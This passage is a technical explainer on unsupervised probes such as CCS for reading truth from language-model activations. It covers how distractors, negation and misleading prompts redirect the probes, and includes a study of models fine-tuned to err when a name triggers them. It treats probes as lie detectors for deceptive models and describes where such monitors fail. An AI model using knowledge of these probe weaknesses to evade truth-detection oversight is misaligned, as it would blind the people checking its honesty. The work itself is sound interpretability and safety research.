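With the ordinary prompt, the probes were accurate on both halves. With the altered prompt, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's answer on companies, while accuracy on the other topics stayed high. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly still gave the correct answer on companies, but a plot of the principal components showed four distinct clusters, which the researchers took as a sign that these methods could also have divided the texts by Alice's answers.

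Matching words can't explain this result, because the altered introduction is the same for every description and Alice has not yet said anything about the new one. To reproduce her answers, a probe has to use a feature that combines the correct category with whether the text is about a company. The probe could still be tracking which answer is more likely to come next, since the examples make Alice's wrong answers predictable. This experiment is somewhat better evidence than the second that a probe can pick up a character's point of view, but it doesn't establish that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

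A split between seeds is arguably worse for a user than a uniform failure. About half of the probes would be right about companies and the rest systematically wrong, but all of them would look good on the other topics.

The team also looked for more natural examples of this effect. They built a set of statements that linked mistaken beliefs to political stances and tried to show that CCS could recover a political group's beliefs. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy, so the evidence for simulated beliefs still comes from the Alice experiment.

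### Three ordinary prompts

The last experiment adds no distractor. Farquhar and colleagues took TruthfulQA, paired each question with either a true or a false answer, and asked whether the answer was true. They compared three prompts that a researcher might plausibly use:

- The default prompt contains only the question, the proposed answer and the request to judge it.
- The literal prompt begins with an instruction to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
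- The professor prompt attributes the same instruction to a "Professor Smith" and presents the answers as his.

On Chinchilla, accuracy was lowest with the default prompt, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. The instruction in the other two prompts therefore seems to help, whether or not the prompt mentions the professor. In the plots, true and false answers formed no visible clusters under the default prompt but were somewhat more clearly separated under the other two.

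Farquhar and colleagues call these differences irrelevant aspects of the prompt. They argue that if a method detected knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter. I think this is too strong a claim about the model.

The professor's instruction comes from the original TruthfulQA work, which found that it also improved the answers models wrote. The instruction may therefore change what the model computes about each answer. If so, the probe is detecting a real difference.

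That defence doesn't help anyone choose a prompt. The researchers knew the default was the worst of the three only because TruthfulQA includes correct answers. TruthfulQA is also hard for CCS in general, and the 63% in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* was the best score from any layer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared training on several wordings at once, as Burns and colleagues did, with training on a single wording. They found no major difference on IMDB, DBpedia and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. A single wording was slightly worse on BoolQ for two of the models and slightly better in a couple of other cases. The comparison used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show whether using several wordings would protect a probe when only some of them contain a distractor.

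### Weaker effects in other models

The results in the appendices are less uniform than the headline ones. The table summarises what happened when Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiments on the two T5 models.

| Change to the prompt | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Similar to Chinchilla on IMDB and BoolQ, with lower accuracy; near chance on DBpedia | More resistant, though some CCS runs sort by the word |
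| Stated opinion | One mention is enough | Needs several mentions; CCS runs then split |
| Implied opinion | About 60% on other topics and much better on companies, with either prompt | High accuracy on all topics, with either prompt |
| TruthfulQA wording | Mostly near chance | K-means clearly better with the professor prompt |

T5-FLAN-XXL was the least affected. A single mention of Alice's opinion had too little effect to show clearly, so the researchers used five mentions in their main test of this model. With enough repetitions, its probes also tracked her opinion. The researchers suspect that instruction training made the model more robust. The comparison with T5-11B, which has the same architecture and size, supports this, but it is only one pair of models.

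They were more cautious about the model's good results in the implied-opinion test. The top principal component separated the texts by which choice was correct, but another grouping separated companies from everything else. They thought it was partly luck that the grouping by correct choice was the more prominent of the two.

Chinchilla, the model with the most dramatic results, was less affected on DBpedia. With "Banana" and "Shed" added to the texts, the top principal component still corresponded to the correct choice and the second to the random word, so CRC-TPC and k-means still did well. CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the random word.

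The paper's main text describes the differences between TruthfulQA prompts as less systematic in the T5 models, but an appendix caption describes the pattern as the same in all models. The main text's more cautious description seems right, because T5-11B is mostly at chance.

### Pairs made by negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) built contrast pairs from a statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", instead of attaching two answers to a question. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so these pairs suit the logic of CCS just as well.

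They used statements about science and companies, and read activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model with 60 layers. CCS reached a very low loss, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, depending on the run. The table gives their detailed results.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
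| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes detected negation. They gave nearly every plain statement a high output and nearly every negated one a low output. These outputs are consistent and confident, which is why the losses were low, but accuracy was close to chance because about half of the plain statements are true. At layer 52, the probe found some other feature that was no more accurate.

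Normalisation should have prevented this, and the first version of the paper reported that normalisation had failed. But the probes in the table are small neural networks with a hidden layer, not linear probes. Normalisation gives the plain and the negated statements the same average, so a linear probe can't separate them by their averages. A network with a hidden layer can still use other differences, such as how the numbers in an activation vary together.

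Levinstein and Herrmann later corrected the point in a shorter version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, saying that normalisation failed only for the non-linear probes. They reported the linear probes separately, with scores of 53% to 56% and losses of 0.002 to 0.004. In a note in the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, they thank Daniel Filan for pointing out that the linear probes could not separate plain statements from negated ones. The linear probes had still found directions with a low loss that were unrelated to truth.

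Nobody knows what those directions represent, and they may not represent anything in particular. The company data included only 550 negations, while an activation contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe has enough weights to reach a low loss while sorting the pairs in almost any way.

The choice of layer may also have contributed. All three layers are close to the output, and a commenter on the shorter version reported that the best labelled probe for Llama-3.3-70B was at layer 22 of 80. Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes reached 99% on simple statements about cities, but with a different model, a middle layer and pairs that differed in the answer. The low accuracy on LLaMA 30b therefore can't be attributed to negation alone.

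Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with labels, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They first trained on plain statements about other topics, then added labelled negations about one topic and tested on negations about the other. The ranges cover the three layers.

| Topic | Plain statements | Negations, trained on plain statements only | Negations, trained on some negations too |
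|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18% on the negated scientific facts, because it would misjudge the negated version of every fact it had judged correctly. The probes actually scored 37% to 41%, which suggests that they responded to negation to some extent but mostly judged the statement without the "not", so labels alone didn't solve the problem.

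Later results are more encouraging. A commenter discussing *How well do truth probes generalise* reported that truth probes on LLaMA-2-70B often worked well on negated statements, even though the true negations strongly tended to be the less likely sentences. This suggests that the probes weren't simply measuring likelihood. *Truth is Universal* addresses the failure on negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann found, and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. That failure therefore looks like a weakness of particular probes and training data, not a limit on what language models represent.

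### Are the distractors too artificial?

The datasets in the Alice and "Banana" experiments are artificial, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that a feature as drastic as "Banana" or "Shed" is unlikely to occur in real data. But they argue that researchers don't always know which distractors their data contain. For example, the questions might happen to begin with either "What" or "Why" without anyone noticing. The words that researchers use to describe a problem might also reflect their own misunderstanding.

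This shows that hidden distractors are possible, but a subtle pattern may not be prominent enough to redirect a probe. The inserted distractors were unusually clean because they appeared in every text, split the data in half and had no connection to the right answer.

One T5-11B result supports the researchers' concern. In the implied-opinion test, the model's CCS probes seem to have learned mainly whether a topic was "company", even with the ordinary prompt and no misleading phrase inserted. Choosing "company" whenever it fits gives the right answer on the company texts but helps little on the rest. The probes probably learned this because half of the texts in the dataset were about companies.

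In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested more realistic distractors on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model two solutions to each grade-school mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect, and altered one of the two at random. When they added a character who agreed with the altered solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most prominent of the three features to the model. These losses are much smaller than the collapse in accuracy on Chinchilla, so a distractor can lower accuracy only partly or hardly at all.

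They then used data that already contained competing features. LIAR is a collection of political claims labelled for both factual accuracy and political stance, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Even when the prompt was about a claim's accuracy, the labels that CCS and CRC-TPC produced matched political stance better than accuracy. This may be partly because a model of this size lacks information about whether many of the claims are true.

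Civil Comments is a set of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from CCS and CRC-TPC matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The model's lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for these results, because the model can classify the comment from its text.

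## Why can a small change redirect the whole probe?

Many features besides truth satisfy the CCS loss equally well, and the one a probe finds depends largely on how much each feature varies in the activations. When truth and a distractor vary by similar amounts, a small change to the texts can make the distractor vary more than truth, and the probe then measures the distractor instead.

### What the loss allows

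Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about the CCS loss. The first starts with any yes-or-no feature of the questions, called h. It could be the correct answer, or it could be whether the question contains the letter "k". For each question, h is either 1 or 0. Now take a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text:

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its answers are exactly h. The proof only requires putting the two outputs into the loss:

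consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

The second line holds because h is 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is zero. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can achieve a lower loss. CCS's prediction is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which both equal h.

There are about a million ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions. Each set of answers has a probe with zero loss, but only one set is entirely correct.

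Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers probes with any outputs. It starts with a trained probe and an arbitrary list of target answers. A new probe keeps the trained probe's outputs where its answer matches the target and subtracts both outputs from one where it doesn't. This new probe gives all the target answers and has the same loss as the trained one. The table shows this for one question.

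| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss (symmetric) | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Flipped | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | No |

The consistency loss stays the same because the outputs now sum to 0.9 instead of 1.1, which is equally far from one. The confidence loss stays the same because the symmetric version uses the smallest of four numbers, and flipping only rearranges them. The theorem needs this symmetric version. Under the original confidence loss, the flipped probe would have a loss of 0.01 and the unflipped one 0.04, so the wrong answer would have the lower loss.

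Both theorems are about which probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues say that CCS might not learn such probes, and that the form it uses might not even be able to express them. The probe in the proof could be a lookup table with an entry for every question. A linear probe has only a direction and a constant, so it can't reproduce an arbitrary list of answers unless the activations allow it.

A probe can often fit the training pairs in a small dataset without finding a feature that the model represents because, as Schouten and Bloem note, such datasets can easily have fewer examples than an activation has numbers. But the probe needs such a feature to sort new questions by the same rule.

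The theorems refute one argument for CCS, that a probe with a low loss must have found truth, but CCS may still usually find truth. Farquhar and colleagues attribute what a probe finds to inductive biases, meaning whatever makes training favour one solution over another that fits equally well. These biases may depend on the prompt, the training algorithm or the model, and the researchers know of no robust argument that any of these biases favours knowledge. They compare their result to a 2019 finding by Locatello and colleagues that networks seemingly can't learn to separate the underlying factors in their data without supervision.

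### How a random word gets past normalisation

Some CCS runs perfectly separated texts ending in "Banana" from texts ending in "Shed", which seems impossible at first. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that outputs 1 for every text ending in "Banana" outputs 1 for both halves, and its consistency loss is 1, the worst possible. Samuel Marks raised this objection soon after the paper came out. Rohin Shah, one of its authors, replied that the probe detects a combination of the random word and the answer word, not "Banana" alone.

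Some simple algebra shows how this works. It is an illustration with made-up strengths, not a measurement of any model. Three quantities describe each text, and each is either +1 or −1:

- s is the answer word attached to the text, +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative".
- t is the correct answer for the review, +1 for positive and −1 for negative.
- d is the distractor, +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed".

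The product st is +1 when the attached answer is correct, so it represents whether the text is true. The product sd is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. So sd is a form of exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Suppose the model stores four features in four perpendicular directions, so that four numbers describe an activation:

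activation = (c·s, e·d, a·st, b·sd)

Here c, e, a and b are the strengths of the features. Among the "positive" texts, s is always +1, and if the correct answers and the random words are balanced, t and d each average zero. The average activation of these texts is therefore (c, 0, 0, 0), and for the "negative" texts it is (−c, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting each average from its own group gives:

normalised activation = (0, e·d, a·st, b·sd)

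Normalisation has removed the answer word but left both products. CRC-TPC then subtracts the "negative" text's activation from the "positive" one. The distractor's own direction cancels, because d is the same in both halves, and the products double:

difference = (0, 0, 2at, 2bd)

The difference varies along only two directions, with variance 4a² for truth and 4b² for the distractor. CRC-TPC picks the direction with the larger variance, so it finds the truth direction only if a is greater than b. The next table uses a = 1 and b = 1.2 and omits the two coordinates that have become zero.

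| Correct answer | Random word | Difference along the truth direction | Difference along the distractor direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 2 | 2.4 |
| Positive | Shed | 2 | −2.4 |
| Negative | Banana | −2 | 2.4 |
| Negative | Shed | −2 | −2.4 |

CRC-TPC would sort these texts by the random word and score 50% on sentiment. If b fell from 1.2 to 0.9, CRC-TPC would sort them by sentiment and score 100%. The model's representation of sentiment would be the same in both cases.

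CCS behaves a little differently because its loss in this example has two separate low points, one at the truth direction and one at the distractor direction. A probe that uses only one of these directions gives opposite outputs to the two halves of every pair, so it can be both consistent and confident. A probe that mixes them is still consistent, but it is less confident on texts where the two features point in opposite ways. Gradual training from a random start can settle in either low point, even if the other is slightly lower. This would explain why the CCS runs split into two groups while CRC-TPC always gave the same answer.

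The algebra also shows why label balance matters. If 90% of the correct answers were positive, the variance along the truth direction would fall from 4a² to 1.44a², and a distractor only 0.6 times as strong as truth could match it. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance harms CCS and other methods that use contrast pairs.

More normalisation would not obviously help. A researcher who knew about the distractor could remove it by normalising the "Banana" and "Shed" texts separately. But as Shah pointed out, truth in these datasets is itself a combination of the answer word and the review's sentiment, so a general procedure that removed every such combination would also remove truth.

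### Do models really contain these combinations?

All of this depends on b being greater than zero, which isn't guaranteed. If a model stores two features in two directions, their four possible combinations sit at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the two left corners from the two right ones, or one corner from the other three, but it can't separate one diagonal pair from the other, which is what exclusive-or requires. To make that separation possible, the model has to compute something extra and store it in a third direction.

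It's easy to see why a model would do this for Alice's stated opinion. The product sd records whether the answer word matches the word for her opinion, and detecting whether two words match is useful in many ways for predicting text. This explanation doesn't apply to "banana" and "positive", which have no such connection.

Shah thought models might compute these combinations anyway, because they are useful for later steps. If a model stores two features and their exclusive-or in three directions, it can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features as a weighted sum. He said his team had seen this pattern in unpublished plots, though he couldn't remember whether they used "Banana" and "Shed" or another distractor. He didn't claim the pattern would hold for every pair of features.

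Marks found it hard to believe that a model stores every combination of its features, for two reasons. First, the number of directions would grow exponentially with the number of features. Ten features have 1,013 combinations of two or more. Second, ordinary probes would stop working on new data. Suppose that features f and g are each +1 or −1, that the model stores f, g and their product fg with equal strength, and that a researcher trains a labelled probe for f on texts where g is always −1. On those texts fg equals −f, so the probe learns to use f − fg, which equals 2f. On new texts where g is +1, f − fg is always zero, so the probe can't detect f. Real probes often work much better than that when the topic changes.

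In January 2024, Marks tested the claim on LLaMA-2-13B, using 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and their negations. He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" before the rest, then recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop. He trained supervised linear probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The probes detected whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. They also detected the exclusive-or of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including that of "Alice" and "not", a combination with no apparent use.

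He then normalised the plain and the negated statements separately, as CCS does with the two halves of its pairs. After this, as the algebra predicts, linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect the combination of "not" with "Alice" and of "not" with truth. He got similar results from random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". This setup closely copies the disputed experiment but uses a different model.

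Marks conceded that Shah had been right. He also ran a control in which he shuffled the numbers inside each of the model's weight matrices, which left the model unable to do anything useful. A probe can reach 75% accuracy on an exclusive-or without any extra direction by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, which is right in three of the four cases. On the shuffled model, the probe for the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" did no better than 75%. So something the model learned in training must produce the exclusive-or, and it isn't just an accident of having thousands of numbers to choose from.

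Other attempts gave weaker results. One researcher combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model, where probes scored over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the exclusive-or. Others tried Pythia-70m, a very small model, where probes exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. Marks showed that models can store combinations with no obvious use, but it remains unclear how often they do.

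The disagreement is partly about what "represent" means. Marks deliberately used a weak definition, under which a model linearly represents a feature if some linear probe can classify it accurately, even if the model doesn't use that direction for anything. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise distinguishes features that a model represents linearly from those that are also linearly accessible, meaning that a linear probe can extract them. It finds that this distinction affects how many features can fit in a layer. A linearly accessible feature can redirect an unsupervised probe even if the model doesn't use it.

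Nobody has settled why the combinations appear. One suggestion in the discussion of Marks's results was interference, where a model crowded with features may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a probe can pick up any systematic difference. Marks favored the explanation that a probe adds up weak signals from many other features, though he wasn't satisfied with it. Shah expected combinations to arise partly by accident and partly because they are useful, and expected combinations of three or more features to be rarer.

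Most participants agreed that the combinations tend to be less prominent than the basic features. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth. Shah argued that ordinary probes could therefore still work. If f is stored with twice the strength of fg, the labelled probe from the previous example learns to give f more weight. Its score falls from 5f on the training texts to 3f on the new ones, but the sign, and so the answer, stays correct.

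*Compressed Computation* (2025) supports this with a small network trained on a simple logical task. A linear readout could recover both a basic feature and an exclusive-or from the network, but the exclusive-or needed much larger weights. Most training methods for labelled probes penalise large weights, so they would tend to favour the basic feature.

CCS and CRC-TPC lack this protection. Normalisation removes the answer word's signal, and comparing the two halves of each contrast pair cancels the distractor's own signal. This leaves truth and the distractor's combination with the answer word. Even a combination too faint to disturb an ordinary probe may now be the largest signal left. Shah guessed that without normalisation, CCS would have learned the answer word in nearly all of his team's experiments.

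### Why the most prominent feature wins

CRC-TPC chooses the direction with the most variance by design. CCS also favors high-variance directions, although its loss has no variance term. Schouten and Bloem traced this effect to the confidence loss. A linear probe needs a projection far from zero to give an output near 0 or 1, and for weights of a given size, projections are larger along directions where the activations vary more.

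On IMDB, probes trained only on the consistency loss had directions with almost no similarity to the top few principal components of the activations. Adding the confidence loss moved the probes towards those components, and probes trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component.

These high-variance directions were also more accurate. The consistency loss alone did badly on IMDB. On four other datasets where CCS is reliable, it scored only 64% to 70%, while the full method scored 93% to 100% and the confidence loss alone scored 94% to 100%.

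The consistency loss does so badly alone because a probe can satisfy it trivially. Suppose activations hardly vary along some direction, so that every projection lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The outputs will all be within 0.0025 of 0.5, and any two will add up to almost exactly one, regardless of what the texts are about. Schouten and Bloem tried to block this by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions in which the training data doesn't vary at all. With both changes, the consistency loss alone still scored only 58% to 74% across the five datasets, presumably because directions with very little variation remained available.

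The confidence loss is therefore necessary, but it works by pulling the probe towards whatever varies most, which helps when truth is prominent and hurts when it isn't. According to Schouten and Bloem, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) describes CCS in similar geometric terms, as a compromise between a probe's angle to the sums of the paired activations and its angle to their differences. Farquhar and colleagues add that that paper's modified loss improved accuracy even though the probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes it harder to interpret those outputs as the model's probabilities.

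If variance explains most of CCS's accuracy, simpler methods should do about as well. Emmons (2023) pointed out in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* that the original results already showed this. CRC-TPC reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, and a related method that looks for a direction along which the differences form two groups reached 98%.

Those percentages make the simpler methods look better than they are, because guessing would already score 50%. Emmons gives average accuracies of 71.2% for CCS, 69.8% for the two-group method and 69.2% for CRC-TPC (slightly below the 70.1% average of the five models' results). CRC-TPC keeps about 91% of CCS's gain over guessing, and the two-group method keeps about 93%. Emmons suggests that the remaining difference may have nothing to do with consistency, because CCS can adjust the constant in its probe while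 the other methods always divide the texts at zero.

The comparison has a complication, which Emmons credits to Nora Belrose. Let X be the projection of the normalised "Yes" text onto some direction and Y the projection of the "No" text. Both average zero, so the variance that CRC-TPC maximises is:

variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So CRC-TPC also rewards a kind of consistency. Its success suggests that the particular loss in CCS adds little beyond the variance of the differences, but it doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant.

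Similar accuracy doesn't prove that two methods find the same thing, since they could be wrong about different questions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measured how often CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answer, averaged over 10 CCS seeds. They compared this with the agreement expected from two unrelated methods of the same accuracy. If one method is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

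expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two probes with accuracies of 90% and 85% made independent errors on yes-or-no questions, they would agree on (0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.15), or 78%, of them. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more than this formula predicts in every case they tested. They took this as support for Emmons and as a sign that their findings may also apply to future methods with different motivations.

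Two methods that both track truth will tend to fail on the same hard questions, though, so they can easily agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. At accuracies of 90% and 85%, independent errors would give 78% agreement, and any higher figure, up to the maximum of 95%, would pass the test. The test is more informative when both accuracies are near 50%. Unrelated methods would then agree half the time, so much higher agreement would mean that both have found the same feature and that it isn't truth.

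### When two features are nearly tied

A method that follows the largest variance is stable as long as one direction is clearly ahead. Mathematicians have a general result about this, the Davis–Kahan theorem. It limits how far the top principal component can turn when the data changes. In one common version:

sine of the angle ≤ 2 × size of the change ÷ gap

The gap is the difference between the largest variance and the second-largest. The size of the change is the largest amount by which it raises or lowers the variance along any direction. A small change can turn the top component only slightly if the gap is wide. But when the gap is narrow, the right-hand side may exceed one, and the theorem then doesn't limit how far the component can turn, because a sine is never greater than one.

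A hypothetical two-dimensional example illustrates the difference. Truth varies along one axis and a distractor along the other, and the two start out uncorrelated. The change then either makes them slightly correlated, with a covariance of 0.1, or moves 0.1 of variance from truth to the distractor.

| Variance of truth and distractor | Turn after adding a covariance of 0.1 | Turn after moving 0.1 of variance |
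|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.0 | 32° | 90° |
| 3 and 1 | 3° | 0° |

The turns in the middle column come from the formula tan(2 × angle) = 2 × 0.1 ÷ gap. With a gap of 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 and the angle is 32 degrees. With a gap of 2, the right-hand side is 0.1 and the angle is about 3 degrees. In the last column, the near-tied variances become 1.0 for truth and 1.1 for the distractor, so the top component switches to the distractor's axis. The same change to the other pair gives 2.9 and 1.1, so truth still has the larger variance.

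In the near-tied case, a covariance of 0.1 means only that the distractor matches the correct answer in about 55% of pairs instead of 50%. A random assignment of two words to 100 reviews will often be that uneven. A researcher could therefore get a noticeably different direction just by drawing a new sample.

In this example, a turn of 32 degrees moves the texts on which truth and the distractor disagree to about a third of their former distance from the dividing line. This doesn't change any answers if the activations form tight clusters, because every text stays on the correct side. If the activations are spread out, many of these texts will cross the line, but no others will.

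A change of order like this would explain why CRC-TPC collapsed at the full stop on the cities data, where truth moved from the first component to the second. The pattern is less clear on harder datasets such as SNLI. At the answer token on SNLI, the first and third components each score 77% even though they are perpendicular, so no single component captures truth.

Schouten and Bloem also examined the gap more directly by replacing the CCS loss with a calculation that scores each direction by how strongly the two halves of each pair oppose each other. This score is called an eigenvalue. On Amazon reviews, where CCS always works, the first eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest. On SNLI, where some seeds fail, the eigenvalues are much closer together. They report that the eigenvalues were consistently closer together on the datasets where CCS was less reliable. This fits the explanation,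 but the pattern comes from nine datasets and one model, and the eigenvalues are not quite the variances that CRC-TPC uses.

A distractor can dominate even when no one has inserted it, as happened with COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. Two directions stood out from the others. Schouten and Bloem examined the texts with the most extreme projections on the first direction and found that it separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. In one question, a host served dinner to his guests, and the choices were that they went hungry or that they were gracious, so the answers differed in sentiment as well as plausibility. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

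A researcher can compute these eigenvalues without labels and use them as a warning sign. If the top few are close together, small changes to the data may well produce a different probe. A wide gap suggests that the probe is stable, but the most prominent feature may still be something like Alice's opinion.

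## Does a trained probe hold up on changed texts, and do labels help?

A probe trained on ordinary texts and then frozen can stay accurate on prompts that make the model answer wrongly, and CCS on UnifiedQA is the best example. On other models, misleading prompts also reduce the probe's accuracy, and a long conversation can push CCS's accuracy below chance on basic factual questions. Labelled probes usually do better on changed texts, but they fail in many of the same ways.

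### Misleading prompts

In November 2023, a research team trained CCS on ordinary prompts from the original datasets, then scored the frozen probe on four altered versions of the prompts. Two versions added the question "What is the incorrect answer?", one before the ordinary prompt and one after it. The other two began by naming a possible answer, correct in one version and incorrect in the other, without saying whether it was correct. For comparison, the team scored the model's own answers, 100 random probes, and a probe trained with labels on the ordinary prompts.

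UnifiedQA gave the most striking result. When the request for the incorrect answer came first, the model's own accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, while CCS's accuracy went from 81% to 80%. CCS's answer differed from the model's on 70% of the questions and was correct in 86% of those cases. Across all four altered versions, CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA was at least 67%, and the model's own was at most 55%.

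The team suggested that CCS could therefore detect falsehoods in UnifiedQA's answers by flagging any answer it disagrees with. But on ordinary prompts, CCS disagreed with the model on 24% of questions and was right in only 51% of those cases, so about half of the flags would be wrong. This method would also miss some false answers. On the prompt with the largest effect, CCS and the model agreed on 30% of questions. About 60 points of CCS's 80% accuracy came from disagreements, leaving about 20 points from the questions where they agreed, so both were wrong on about a third of those questions.

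Burns and colleagues proposed lie detection as a stress test for CCS, and this experiment comes close to that test. But a model that answers incorrectly because it was prompted to is following instructions, so the result doesn't show whether CCS would work on a model that deceives its users.

Results on the other models were weaker. The team excluded GPT-J because its answers were barely better than chance on ordinary prompts. For every other model, the model's own accuracy fell below 50% on at least one altered prompt. CCS usually lost accuracy too, though less than the model did, and the probes trained with labels did better than CCS.

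The worst results came from DeBERTa when the prompt began by naming the incorrect answer. Every method scored below 31%, including the probe trained with labels on ordinary texts. A score that far below 50% means that the probes still separated the texts but mostly put them in the wrong groups. The prefix may have had the same effect as Alice's stated opinion, since the text that ends with the incorrect answer now repeats a word from earlier in the prompt.

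### Why frozen and retrained probes behave differently

The UnifiedQA result need not contradict the experiments in which CCS followed a random word or Alice's opinion. In those experiments, the researchers trained a new probe on the altered texts, so the distractor could change which direction the probe learned. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* reported those failures on Chinchilla, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reports that most CCS probes also fell to chance on Mistral-7B when the texts included Alice's opinion.

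In the previous section's example, truth has a strength of 1 and the distractor a strength of 1.2. A probe retrained on these texts with CRC-TPC follows the distractor, which varies more than truth, but a probe trained and frozen before the distractor was added may already point along the truth direction. If that direction is perpendicular to the distractor's, adding the distractor doesn't change the frozen probe's output.

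A frozen probe can work without being exactly perpendicular to the distractor. If it gives truth a weight of 1 and the distractor a weight of 0.5, the distractor contributes at most 0.6 to the output, so truth still determines every answer. With a weight of 0.9, the distractor contributes 1.08 and determines the answer whenever the two conflict. Training on texts without the distractor does nothing in particular to keep that weight small. The new text may also change how the model represents truth, and then even a perfect frozen direction can fail.

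*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* compares the two kinds of training on the same models. The researchers fine-tuned these models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept Bob's sums when the first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, then retrained the unsupervised probes on texts of every kind, including Bob's.

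The table shows how much of the gap between Bob's errors and correct knowledge each probe recovered on Bob's hard questions. A score of 0 matches a labelled probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a score of 1 matches a labelled probe trained and tested on Alice's texts.

| Probe, using contrast pairs | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (labelled) | 0.75 | – |
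| Difference between averages (labelled) | 0.72 | – |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.54 | 0.36 |

For CCS, the drop from 0.54 to 0.15 corresponds to a fall in AUROC from about 0.71 to 0.58. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment on recurrent networks and reports a similar fall for CCS, from about 0.70 to 0.54.

Training on everything adds hard questions as well as Bob's texts, so Bob's name may not account for the whole drop. Unsupervised probes are attractive because researchers can train them on the texts they want to check, but doing so made the probes worse here. CCS and CRC-TPC did better when researchers trained them only on easy questions that the model answered truthfully. Choosing those texts requires knowing where the model is trustworthy, which is a form of supervision.

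### Context that should be irrelevant

Misleading prompts are an extreme case. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied how a probe's output for one statement depends on the sentences before it. They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction training.

They compared two unsupervised probes, CCS and a variant called contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), with two that use labels. CCR looks for a plane in which the two halves of each pair are mirror images. It trains more stably than CCS and performs similarly. The labelled probes were logistic regression and mass-mean probing, which uses the difference between the average activations of true and false texts.

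Each test has a hypothesis and one or more premises. For example, the hypothesis might be that New York has its shortest period of daylight in December, and a premise might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere. The premise effect is how much the probe's output for the hypothesis changes when the premise comes before it. If the output rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the premise effect is 0.20.

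The researchers defined four error scores, each measured relative to the premise effect:

- **E1** measures how much the output changes when random characters replace the premise.
- **E2** measures how much it changes when an unrelated premise replaces the real one.
- **E3** measures how far the output still moves in the original direction when the text says that the premise is incorrect.
- **E4** measures the difference between the outputs when the text says that the premise is correct and when it says that it is incorrect.

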